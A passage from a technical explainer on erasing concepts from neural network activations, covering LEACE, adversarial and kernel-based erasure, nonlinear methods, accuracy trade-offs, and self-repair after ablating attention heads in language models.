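r(x) = x − S(S′V⁻¹S)⁻¹S′V⁻¹x.

The same formula works for a concept with several categories. S then has a column for each category except one, because the other columns determine it.

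In the two-activation example, x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. Only x₁ covaries with the concept, so S = (1, 0)′. The formula gives u = x₁ − x₂ = z and subtracts z from the first activation, which leaves (e, e). This removes exactly the concept, with a mean squared change of 1. The projection recommended in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* sets x₁ to zero, which also hides the concept, but the mean squared change is the average of (z + e)², which is 2. Both results contain the same information, but (e, e) is closer to what the later layers received in training.

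Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT's activations for short biographies labelled with gender and profession. Logistic regression could no longer predict gender better than chance, while a classifier's accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. For a given profession, the classifier was right more often for one gender than for the other. LEACE reduced the typical gap from 19.8 percentage points to 8.4, but the gap rose to 15.8 points when they retrained the profession classifier on the edited activations. The retrained linear classifier's accuracy therefore still differed by gender, even though no linear classifier could predict gender from those activations.

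### What equal averages can hide

LEACE does nothing when a concept depends only on a combination of activations. In the earlier example, known as the XOR problem, activations a and b are each +1 or −1 at random, and the concept is whether they match. The concept is then the product ab. Its covariance with a is E[a²b] = E[b] = 0, and the same holds for b, so S is zero and LEACE leaves the activations unchanged.

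Two ordinary neurons are enough to read the concept. One outputs a + b if positive and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same with −a − b. Their outputs add up to 2 when a and b match and to 0 when they don't. The sum a + b averages zero in both groups, as LEACE requires, but it is always 0 in one group and +2 or −2 in the other. Replacing negative values with 0 turns this difference in spread into a difference in averages, so the next layer can detect the concept even though the original averages were equal.

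Erasure can even create such a pattern. Suppose one activation is +1 for women and −1 for men, and another is +1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons. Suppose also that half the people are women, and that 90% of the women are nurses and 90% of the men are surgeons. The covariance between gender and profession is then 0.8. LEACE sets the gender activation to zero and subtracts 0.8 times gender from the profession activation, which gives:

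| | Nurse | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| Man | 1.8 | −0.2 |

The average is zero for women (0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.8) and also for men, so no linear classifier can achieve a lower log loss than a constant guess. Yet each of the four values occurs for only one gender, so a nonlinear classifier can recover gender exactly from the edited activation. Before the edit, the activation encoded only profession and revealed gender only to the extent that profession did. A linear classifier that is also given the profession can now recover gender exactly too, because among nurses the value is higher for men.

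He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the conflict is general for linear erasure. If a concept is associated with the task, and linear classifiers can still get a signal about the task from the edited activations, then erasure can't simultaneously hide the concept from them in the whole population and among inputs with the same task label.

They tested the practical effect on 19,237 chest x-rays. The permitted task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After LEACE, a linear classifier's AUC for detecting a collapsed lung fell from 0.907 to 0.731. Collapsed lungs with a tube became harder to detect than those without, just as the activation for female nurses shrank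 to 0.2. A small neural network's AUC fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, so most of the information about the diagnosis was still in the activations. Most of the information about the tube was still there too, since classifiers could detect it among patients with the same diagnosis with an AUC of 0.771, down from 0.870 before the edit.

A routine check would have missed this. Classifiers that saw only the edited activations detected the tube with an AUC of 0.804, below the 0.886 possible from the diagnosis alone. Someone comparing the two figures might conclude that the activations revealed nothing beyond the diagnosis.

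He and colleagues therefore adapted LEACE to equalise the averages separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung. This raised the linear AUC for the diagnosis to 0.865 and left the AUC for the tube within each diagnosis almost unchanged, at 0.767. But the new version does not hide the association between tube and diagnosis, so classifiers given only the activations detected the tube better, with an AUC of 0.857. The choice of version depends on whether a developer needs to hide the concept completely or only beyond what the task already reveals.

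*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) requires the edit to preserve the covariance between the activations and the task. But when the concept is binary, its edit deletes the same direction as LEACE, so linear classifiers retrained to the optimum make the same predictions after either edit. On the x-rays, He and colleagues found that AUC differed by at most 0.009 between the two edits.

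### What later predictions can reveal

A company that erases gender from a model's activations may release only a later classifier's predictions, such as which applicants to interview. Ravfogel and colleagues investigated whether such predictions can still reveal the erased concept.

If a concept and a linear classifier's prediction each have two possible values, the prediction provably can't reveal the concept after erasure, under one further assumption. Suppose a linear classifier uses a model's activations to decide whether to interview each applicant, and someone then guesses the applicant's gender from the decision. Together, the two steps amount to a single linear classifier that guesses gender from the activations. If no such classifier succeeds, neither can the guess based on the decision. The further assumption is that linear classifiers can't predict the concept from the activations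 when they report only two fixed levels of confidence, one on each side of their boundary.

The equal averages that LEACE produces don't guarantee this. In the table above, the sign of the activation gives the profession, which matches the typical gender 90% of the time, so a classifier that splits people at zero gets gender right in 90% of cases. Logistic regression wouldn't learn this split, because the few large values on the wrong side would add too much to its loss. Ravfogel and colleagues also proved a version of their result for accuracy. Suppose half the people have the concept and no linear classifier guesses it with accuracy more than ε above one half. Then the differences in how often a two-way classifier makes each prediction for people with and without the concept add up to at most 4ε.

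Predictions with more than two possible values can reveal far more. In the XOR example, a classifier could have four labels, one for each combination of the signs of a and b. It would compute a weighted sum for each label and choose the label with the largest sum. That label shows whether the signs match, so it reveals the concept completely, even though no linear classifier could read the concept from the activations. This is possible because choosing the largest sum is not a linear operation.

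Ravfogel and colleagues tested both cases on BERT's activations for the biographies, after using RLACE to hide gender. Linear classifiers could then predict gender at most two percentage points better than by always choosing the more common gender. For 15 pairs of professions, ordinary classifiers that chose between the two professions revealed little about gender. When the researchers trained classifiers with more labels specifically to reveal gender, four to eight labels were enough to recover almost all of the information. Those labels no longer stood for professions, so the experiment shows how much can leak rather than how much usually does. But a language model's last step chooses among thousands of tokens, so the guarantee for two-way predictions doesn't cover it.

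### Removing part of speech from every layer

Erasing a concept from one layer of a language model may achieve little, because later layers can compute it again from what remains. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit the edit for the first layer, pass the edited activations through that layer, fit the next edit to the output, and repeat this through the last layer. Fitting all the edits to the unedited model wouldn't work as well, because each edit changes the activations that later layers produce.

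They used this method to remove part of speech from language models in the LLaMA and Pythia families. A separate program labelled the words as nouns, verbs and so on. They fitted the edits on about four million tokens and measured the loss on another four million. The loss is the average number of bits the model needs to predict each byte of text. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions at every layer. They also tried SAL, an older method that deletes the directions along which the activations covary with the concept, as setting x₁ to zero does in the example. The last column gives the loss of a predictor that uses only each token's frequency.

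| Model | Unedited | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
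| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

LEACE more than doubled every model's loss, while deleting random directions hardly changed it. Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. The random-direction control rules out the explanation that deleting any few directions at every layer would do the same damage.

However, the size of the increase is a poor measure of how much the models use part of speech, because it depends on the erasure method. SAL removes the same concept and does more damage in every model. Belrose and colleagues point out that someone who had tried only SAL would have overestimated the concept's effect. LEACE may overestimate it too, because it removes whatever the activations' covariance with part of speech picks up. That can include other properties that differ between nouns and verbs,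 just as LEACE altered the profession activation in the example.

Three of the edited Pythia models also did worse than the predictor that uses only token frequencies. A model missing only part-of-speech information could still have relied on those frequencies, so the extra loss suggests that the edits produced activations unlike any the later layers had received in training. The researchers had seen a sign of this in early experiments, when repeated edits made some models' activations grow until the output was no longer a number. They stopped the growth by mixing LEACE with SAL wherever LEACE would have increased the activations' total variance.

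The random control also has a weakness, because a few random directions among thousands usually carry little of the variation in the activations, whereas those associated with part of speech may carry a lot. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied LEACE to BERT with a stricter control, random edits matched to the concept edits in energy. It measured the distance between the activations for paired sentences that differed in a single respect. Erasing negation reduced these distances by about 3% at layer 3 and 10% at layer 11, while the matched random edits had almost no effect. This is better evidence that the effect is specific to the concept, though it measures changes in the activations rather than in the model's predictions.

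Linear erasure can also leave nonlinear information about the concept in place, so a model may continue to use the concept after the edit. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), INLP and RLACE scored about 0.78 out of 1 for leaving other properties alone but only about 0.3 for how completely they removed the intended one. A small change in behaviour after erasure therefore doesn't prove that the model made little use of the concept.

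The choice of erasure method also affects conclusions about where a model uses a concept. Belrose and colleagues repeated the amnesic probing of part of speech in BERT, one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions without fully hiding part of speech, and did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, had only mild effects until layer 8, and did the most damage at layer 11. INLP's side effects may therefore largely explain the earlier result. Linear probes read part of speech best in earlier layers, so the new experiment supports Elazar and colleagues' broader conclusion that a concept can be easy to decode where the model makes little use of it.

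For some concepts, it isn't clear what the edited activations represent. *LIBERTy* (2026) uses LEACE to estimate how much a concept affects a model's predictions, but only for medical symptoms, which a patient can lack. It treats the erasure of gender or occupation as ill-defined, because changing them means replacing one value with another. LEACE can still give men and women the same average activations, but the edited activations may not resemble those for any real text.

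### Where linear erasure works

Linear erasure works best when the system that uses the edited activations is simple. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) applied it to document embeddings, which search engines compare to find texts on similar subjects. The embeddings of German and French summaries of Swiss court decisions formed a separate cluster for each language. After LEACE removed the language, the clusters merged. The method helped most when the unwanted concept was one of the main ways the documents varied. Here nobody was trying to recover the language, so it didn't matter whether a neural network still could.

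The restriction to linear classifiers matters a great deal if the purpose is to keep a concept from a neural network. He and colleagues applied LEACE to the activations of four image models on photographs of celebrities' faces, labeled for attributes such as smiling. They tested 85 pairs of attributes, one to hide and one to keep. A linear classifier trained and tested on the photographs used to fit the edit had an AUC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, the average AUC, depending on the image model, was between 0.538 and 0.554 for linear classifiers and between 0.863 and 0.903 for small neural networks. The linear classifiers did slightly better than chance because covariances estimated from one sample don't exactly fit another. Small networks could still read the attributes easily, so newer methods such as *MANCE* (2026) add nonlinear erasure on top of LEACE.

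## Erasing a concept from what nonlinear classifiers can read

Researchers have no formula like LEACE's for preventing neural networks from detecting a concept. Most early methods trained a network against a classifier that was continually trained to predict the concept from the network's activations. Newer methods measure how strongly the activations depend on the concept and reduce that dependence directly.

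### Training against an adversary

The adversarial method trains three networks together. An encoder turns an input x into a list of activations h. A task classifier F uses h to predict the task label y, and an adversary A uses h to predict the concept c. This is the game that came up in the discussion of Christiano's post, but with a concept that varies between inputs. The adversary minimises its own loss, L(A(h), c), while the encoder and the task classifier minimise

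L(F(h), y) − λ L(A(h), c),

where λ sets how much weight hiding the concept gets. The encoder therefore does better when the task classifier succeeds and the adversary fails.

Developers usually implement this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer leaves activations unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass. The ordinary gradient trains the adversary to predict the concept better, while the reversed gradient updates the encoder in the direction that makes the adversary's prediction worse.

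This is the right goal in principle. A perfect adversary's average log loss would be H(C|h), the uncertainty about the concept that remains once h is known. The encoder could raise that loss to its maximum, H(C), only by reducing the mutual information between h and the concept to zero. But a real adversary has limited capacity and is still learning, so its loss is higher than H(C|h) and underestimates how much information about the concept the activations contain.

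This can fail badly even in a very small example. Suppose the concept c is +1 or −1, the encoder outputs the single activation sc, and the adversary multiplies it by a weight w to get its score. The adversary's loss is log(1 + e^(−ws)). A gradient step changes w in proportion to s, and the reversed step changes s in proportion to −w. If λ = 1, the two factors are equal, so for very small steps w² + s² stays constant. The pair (w, s) therefore circles the origin and never settles at s = 0, where the concept would be gone. The adversary is right only while w and s have the same sign, which on a small circle is about half the time. But a new classifier trained on the encoder frozen at almost any moment would recover the concept perfectly.

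### A fresh classifier finds what the adversary missed

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested for this kind of failure on tweets. The encoder read each tweet word by word. One task was to predict whether the tweet had contained happy or sad emojis, and another was to predict whether it had mentioned another user, after the researchers had deleted the emojis and mentions. The concepts to hide were the tweet author's race, gender and age. The race labels came from an earlier model that used location and wording, so they mostly distinguish African-American English from Standard American English. Each label was balanced, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

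In the emoji task, the adversary's accuracy fell to around 50% and stayed there, at 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a fresh classifier with the same architecture as the adversary on the same tweets. It predicted race with 56.0% accuracy, and with 59.7% on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training. The table compares encoders trained with and without an adversary.

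| Task | Concept | Concept accuracy, no adversary | Concept accuracy, adversary | Task accuracy, no adversary | Task accuracy, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information about race but very little about gender and age. Larger adversaries, a higher λ and several adversaries at once all helped somewhat, but none removed all the information. With λ above 5, the encoder could no longer learn the task.

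A year later, a team that included Elazar qualified this result in *Adversarial removal of demographic attributes revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019). The fresh classifier for the mention task did poorly on new samples, even from the same kind of text, and the team concluded that it had relied on correlations peculiar to the original data. The gender and age labels covered only 436 Twitter users, so a classifier may have learned some users' habits instead of anything general about men and women. This weakens the evidence that the encoders represented gender. But the adversary was still an unreliable test, because it missed patterns that an identical network then found in the same data.

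### Concepts that come along with a task

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, called it "overlearning" when a model trained on a simple task also learns sensitive concepts that the task doesn't require. They trained classifiers on photographs, health records and text, then tried to infer a second attribute from the activations in the last layer before the output. From a network trained only to tell men's faces from women's, they could identify which of 500 people was in the picture 33.7% of the time, compared with 1.4% by guessing. From another gender classifier, they could infer race almost equally well whether its training photographs showed people of several races or only one. Adversarial training can't hide race in the single-race case, because an adversary can't learn to predict race from data in which everyone is of the same race.

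They also tried censoring the activations, either with adversarial training or by adding random noise and penalising the information the activations contained about the input and the attribute. The table gives some of the accuracies, with the attribute to hide in brackets.

| Task (attribute) | Task: uncensored | Task: adversary | Task: penalty | Attribute: guessing | Attribute: uncensored | Attribute: adversary | Attribute: penalty |
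|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a face (race) | 90.4% | 90.2% | 88.2% | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Gender of a face (identity) | 98.8% | 97.9% | 97.7% | 1.4% | 33.7% | 30.2% | 10.6% |
| Indoor or outdoor scene (type of scene) | 91.4% | 90.8% | 89.8% | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 2.3% |
| Age of a tweet's author (identity) | 76.2% | 58.0% | – | 6.9% | 38.5% | 34.3% | – |
| Identity of a face (whether two faces share a photo) | 77.3% | 52.0% | 29.6% | 68.5% | 88.0% | 70.0% | 82.0% |

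Song and Shmatikov easily recovered some of the hidden information. They trained a separate network to predict race from faces, then learned a mapping from the censored activations to that network's activations. For activations censored by adversarial training, this raised the accuracy of predicting race from 53.3% to 59.4%, close to the uncensored figure. A mapping can't add information about the input, so the censored activations must still have contained information about race that the first classifier didn't use.

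In their abstract, Song and Shmatikov call overlearning intrinsic to some tasks, meaning that no model could learn the task without also learning the attribute. In their conclusion, they say only that it *may* be intrinsic. Their censoring may instead have been weak, and several of their own results support this explanation. Raising the weight on the adversary sometimes made the attribute easier to infer. On three datasets, raising the penalty on information about the attribute stopped the network from learning its task but made the attribute no harder to infer. They say this happened because another term in the loss dominated the rest, which is a problem with the method, not the task.

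The scene photographs are the clearest counterexample. The penalty reduced accuracy in identifying the type of scene from 31.0% to 2.3%, while accuracy on the task, telling whether a scene is indoors, fell by only 1.6 percentage points. Knowing whether a scene is indoors can at most double the chance of guessing its type, to about 2.7%. Even after the mapping trick, accuracy was only 3.1%, so the censored activations revealed little else about the type of scene.

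Overlearning can't be intrinsic to the last layer, because a developer could replace the activations there with the network's final answer, a single bit for "man" or "woman". Task accuracy would stay the same, and the bit would reveal no more about race or identity than the answer does. Overlearning is more plausibly intrinsic to earlier layers, where a network may need general features of faces to work out gender. Song and Shmatikov tested this by attaching new classifiers to various layers of a gender network and fine-tuning the result to recognise individuals. With moderate adversarial training on the first layer, accuracy on the gender task fell by 1.7 points, and the converted networks did between 6.4 points worse and 0.5 points better than networks trained from scratch. So the general features weren't clearly indispensable even in an early layer. The method was sensitive to its settings,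 though, and at double the strength, accuracy on the gender task fell by 45 points.

### Erasing a concept in an expanded space

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) takes a different approach, applying linear erasure to a longer list of features. It uses kernels, functions that compare two lists of activations as if they had first expanded each list into many features. For two activations a and b, one common kernel corresponds to the features 1, a, b, a², b² and ab, up to scale. A linear classifier on these features can solve the XOR problem because ab is one of them. If erasure removes the concept's direction in the expanded space, a classifier that uses the same kernel should no longer detect the concept.

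The method finds that direction by training a classifier and a projection against each other. It then trains a network to turn the original activations into new ones whose expanded features match the edited features. The test used GloVe vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers, for words labelled in the data as male-biased or female-biased. Before erasure, a classifier using any of the kernels could predict the label with over 99% accuracy.

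Erasure worked fairly well against a classifier with the same kernel and settings. Average accuracy fell to 59% for polynomial kernels like the one above and to 69% for Gaussian kernels, which compare inputs by distance. But a polynomial kernel with different settings still reached 98%, and a neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel the researchers used for erasure. Changing a kernel's settings changes the features it uses, so removing a direction from one set of features doesn't necessarily remove the concept from another. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that erasing a concept from all nonlinear classifiers was still an open problem.

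Another of their tests measured how much more closely male names than female names were associated with the sciences as opposed to the arts. Erasure reduced the association by about half, from 1.56 to about 0.74, and by nearly the same amount for every kernel, including the linear one. This result is more encouraging, but it could easily mislead, because a small network could still identify gender almost perfectly.

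### Matching whole distributions

LEACE equalises the average activations of the groups. If the entire distributions were equal, no classifier of any kind could tell the groups apart. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, aim for this with a method called LEOPARD. It measures the distance between two groups by the maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y),

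where x and x′ are random members of one group, y and y′ are random members of the other, and k is a kernel that gives nearby points a high similarity. With a Gaussian kernel, the distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

In the XOR problem, the sum a + b is always 0 in one group and equally often +2 or −2 in the other, and LEACE leaves it unchanged. With the kernel e^(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two points, the expected kernel value is 1 for two points from the first group, about 0.50 for two from the second, and about 0.14 for one from each. MMD² is therefore about 1.23, far from zero.

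LEOPARD reduces this distance by training a projection that keeps r dimensions of the activations and deletes the rest. A projection can't stretch or bend what it keeps, which preserves much of the structure that other tasks need. A lower r erases the concept more thoroughly but also removes more unrelated information. The method works better after a projection based on LEACE has equalised the averages, so the following results include that step.

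On biographies processed by BERT, a classifier could predict gender from the original activations with 99.4% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for guessing. LEOPARD with r = 150 reduced gender accuracy to 55.9% and profession accuracy from 80.0% to 65.5%. With r = 50, gender accuracy fell to 54.1%, but profession accuracy fell too. On tweets, LEOPARD did worse than two older methods that use nonlinear edits. It reduced race accuracy to 57.2% and sentiment accuracy from 75.8% to 70.2%, while the older methods reduced race accuracy to 53.7% and kept sentiment accuracy at 73.9%. Saillenfest and Lemberger explain that a projection is a linear edit, so it may have to delete many dimensions to remove a concept that a network encodes nonlinearly.

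### A decoder that already has the concept

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, drop the restriction to projections. Their encoder turns the activations X into a code Z of 512 numbers. A decoder then tries to rebuild X from Z and the correct value of the concept C. Because the decoder gets the concept separately, the code doesn't need to contain it. Training minimises

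average of ‖X − D(Z, C)‖² + λ HSIC(Z, C).

The first term penalises the loss of any information in the code except information about the concept. HSIC is a kernel-based measure of dependence that, with suitable kernels, is zero only if Z and C are independent. Training uses no adversary, so the circling described above can't occur.

If Z is independent of C, the chain rule for mutual information gives

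I(X;Z) = H(X|C) − H(X|Z,C).

If the decoder also rebuilds X perfectly, the last term is zero. The code then contains H(X|C) bits about the activations, the most that any code that is a function of X and independent of C can contain. In the earlier example, where the activations were z + e and e and the concept was z, the ideal code is e, and a decoder given both e and z can rebuild both activations. Simai and colleagues prove what would follow if training reached this ideal, but they don't claim that it will.

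The method keeps far more useful information than earlier ones. When erasure lowered accuracy for gender to about 56% on BERT's activations for biographies, accuracy for profession was still about 74%, down from 80.5% before erasure. With Obliviator, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, accuracy for profession was about 56%, or about 61% when it could use the profession labels during erasure. These figures come from the best of five training runs.

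The classifiers in that comparison were neural networks with five hidden layers. Kernelized erasure had failed against new kinds of classifier, so it was important to test the codes against other kinds too. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.7% of the time. A different neural network reached 55.6% accuracy, a Gaussian-kernel classifier 54.3%, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples, 56.8%. The same kinds of classifier predicted profession from the codes with 73.3% to 75.4% accuracy.

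The results for dialect were weaker. On the mention task, where guessing would be right about half the time, the neural network predicted dialect with only 52.9% accuracy, but the kernel classifier reached 56.0% and nearest neighbours 57.3%. On the emoji task, all three were within a point of the baseline.

Simai and colleagues also tested for dependence without training a classifier. They measured HSIC on new tweets and compared it with the values they got after shuffling the dialect labels. With samples of 1,000 tweets, the test detected no dependence in 20 attempts. With samples of 5,000, it detected dependence 13 times on the mention task and 10 times on the emoji task, when independent data would produce about one false alarm. On the unedited activations, the test detected dependence every time with just 1,000 tweets, so the method had removed most of the dependence on dialect, but not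 all of it.

### When erasure must cost accuracy

Some of the loss in task accuracy is unavoidable, however good the method. If the code Z is independent of the concept C, then for any task label Y,

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;Y|C) ≤ H(Y|C) = H(Y) − I(Y;C).

The first step holds because I(Z;Y) can't exceed the information that Z contains about Y and C together. That information equals I(Z;C) + I(Z;Y|C), and I(Z;C) is zero. So if the original activations determined the label, complete erasure removes at least I(Y;C) bits of information about it, which is the information that the label and the concept share.

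The loss of accuracy can be severe. Suppose again that half the people are women, that 90% of the women are nurses and that 90% of the men are surgeons. A prediction that is independent of gender must label the same share p of each group as nurses. It is wrong about at least |0.9 − p| of the women and |p − 0.1| of the men. These two error rates add up to at least 0.8. Because the groups are the same size, at least 40% of all predictions are wrong, even if the original activations showed everyone's profession exactly. Saillenfest and Lemberger note that Zhao and Gordon proved a trade-off of this kind in 2022.

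If a concept determines the label, erasing the concept completely also destroys the task. In Song and Shmatikov's face data, a person's identity determines their gender, so activations that were independent of identity would contain no information about gender. Overlearning is intrinsic in this narrow sense. But the gender label alone would reveal only a little about who the person is, so this dependence can't explain why a classifier identified one face in three.

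If the concept is independent of everything worth keeping, the formula requires no loss. Simai and colleagues tested the cases in between on artificial data with three useful quantities, varying how strongly the concept depended on the first. A classifier predicted the concept from the code with near-chance accuracy throughout. As the dependence grew stronger, the code gradually lost information about the first quantity but kept almost all the information about the other two.

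Real data are usually of this mixed kind. In one set of text prompts that Simai and colleagues used, a classifier given only the topic could predict whether a prompt was toxic with 71.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Erasing toxicity completely would therefore also remove some information about the topic. Professions in the biographies likewise differ in their share of women, so part of the fall from 80.5% to about 74% may have been unavoidable. How much is unclear. Older methods did worse, which shows that the loss from any one method is only an upper limit on the unavoidable loss.

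### What failed probes can prove

If a probe can predict a concept C from new data, its accuracy gives a lower bound on leakage. Apart from sampling error, the activations contain at least as much information about C as H(C), the entropy of the concept, minus the probe's average log loss. If the probe fails, the lower bound is near zero, which is compatible with any amount of leakage. If ten different kinds of probe fail, a practical attack by similar means is less likely, but the failures don't give an upper bound on leakage.

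An invertible edit can make a concept harder for probes to detect without removing any information, because reversing the edit recovers the original activations. Simai and colleagues examined MiMiC, an invertible edit that matches the averages and covariances of two groups, on toxic and non-toxic prompts in the language model Qwen2.5-7B. New probes detected toxicity with 86.8% accuracy in the unedited activations and 71.3% in the edited ones, about the accuracy possible from the topic alone. After the researchers reversed the edit, accuracy rose to 84.9%. Their own edit has no inverse because it passes the activations through the shorter code, and the corresponding accuracy was 77.1%.

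Small amounts of leakage can also matter if an attacker has many inputs from the same person. A classifier that is right about 57.3% of tweets gets about 0.015 bits of information from each. But if its errors were independent, a majority vote over 100 tweets by one author would be right about 93% of the time. Its errors on one author's tweets are probably correlated, which would make the vote less accurate, but accuracy on single tweets still understates what an attacker could learn.

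These limits apply only to the edited activations, because LEOPARD and the 2026 method both start from activations that a pretrained model has already computed and leave that model's parameters unchanged. BERT still computes gender from every biography, and anyone who can run it can read gender from its unedited output with over 99% accuracy. The edit hides gender only from a system that receives nothing but the edited activations.

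Putting such an edit inside a language model is harder. Later layers can retrieve the concept from tokens that the edit didn't change, so Simai and colleagues edited only the final activations, just before the model chooses a token. When they replaced these with rebuilt versions at every step, small reconstruction errors accumulated and the text became unusable. They got fluent text by adding only the difference between the decoded toxic and non-toxic versions to the original activations. This made the model's continuations less toxic, but the sum still contained the original activations, so the method steered the model without erasing the concept.

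## Deleting components of a trained language model

If a developer knows which part of a language model handles a concept and deletes only that part, the model can often still give the right answer, even without further training. Later components may take over the missing work, or something that had been counteracting the deleted part may stop doing so.

### Attention heads and ablation

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads and an MLP. An attention head computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current token, then adds a weighted mixture of their information to the current token's residual stream. The MLP is a group of neurons that processes each token separately.

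After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A higher logit means a higher probability. The final residual stream is the sum of the components' outputs, so researchers can split the correct token's logit into contributions from each component. A component's contribution is called its direct effect, and it excludes any effect the component has through later components that use its output.

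To find out what a model does without a head, researchers ablate it, which means replacing its output while the model runs. There are three common replacements:

- zero ablation uses a list of zeros;
- mean ablation uses the head's average output over many texts;
- resample ablation uses the output that the head produced on a different text.

Replacing a head's output with zeros may give the later layers input unlike anything they received in training. A resampled output is one the head produces on other text, but it varies with that text, so researchers average the results over many replacements.

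Ablating a head often lowers the correct token's logit by less than the head's direct effect. If no later component used the head's output, the drop would about equal the direct effect. If some did, one would expect a larger drop, because the ablation would impair those components too.

### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

Kevin Wang and co-authors reported an early case in 2022, in the language model GPT-2 Small. They studied sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to", which should continue with "Mary". Some attention heads, which they called name movers, copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When the researchers ablated these heads, other heads in later layers, which they called backup heads, began to copy the name instead. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might lead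 it to develop backups.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that test factual recall, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated one whole attention layer or one whole MLP at a time, replacing its output with outputs from other prompts in the set.

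"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" describes an example in which ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made the heads in layer 20 contribute more to the original answer. The effect is named after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. The other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLPs, which often lower the leading answer's logit, lowered it less after the ablation. When the ablated layer was near the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

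So dropout isn't necessary for compensation, though it may still encourage it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favor networks that can compensate for losing them. The model was not robust to every deletion. Ablating early attention layers could change the output a lot even though they had almost no direct effect on it, presumably because later layers depended on their outputs.

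### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, investigated whether compensation also occurs on ordinary text when a single head is missing. They define it as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. As an invented example, suppose a head contributes 2.0 logits to the correct token. Someone removes it, and the token's logit falls by only 0.6. Self-repair is then −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4 logits, or 70% of what the head contributed. If the logit had fallen by 2.5, the result would be −0.5, which means that the later components did worse without the head.

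Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated every head in the language model Pythia-1B, one at a time, on 1 million tokens from its training corpus. On average, the rest of the model made up for part of the loss of many heads. The same happened in other model families and sizes. But the amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes there was hardly any, and sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

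Even heads in Pythia-1B's last layer showed self-repair, although no other head or MLP there uses their output. The only remaining step that could compensate was normalisation, in which the model divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its overall size before computing the logits. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing it then shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and the other contributions count for more. The total change is

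Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE.

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Then Δlogit is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. Because the logit falls by 0.21 rather than 0.5, more than half of the head's contribution seems to have been repaired, even though no other component has compensated for its deletion.

This effect depends on the kind of ablation. For one head in a smaller Pythia model, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, S shrank on about 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Across many layers and models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as rough because they had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to get a usable average.

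They also found neurons that oppose the head. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a token's logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Deleting the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. By the formula, 0.7 has been repaired, but the neuron has only stopped subtracting. A few such neurons often had a large effect. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP, the neuron in the final MLP that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But different neurons did this on different texts, and many others changed slightly in ways that largely cancelled out.

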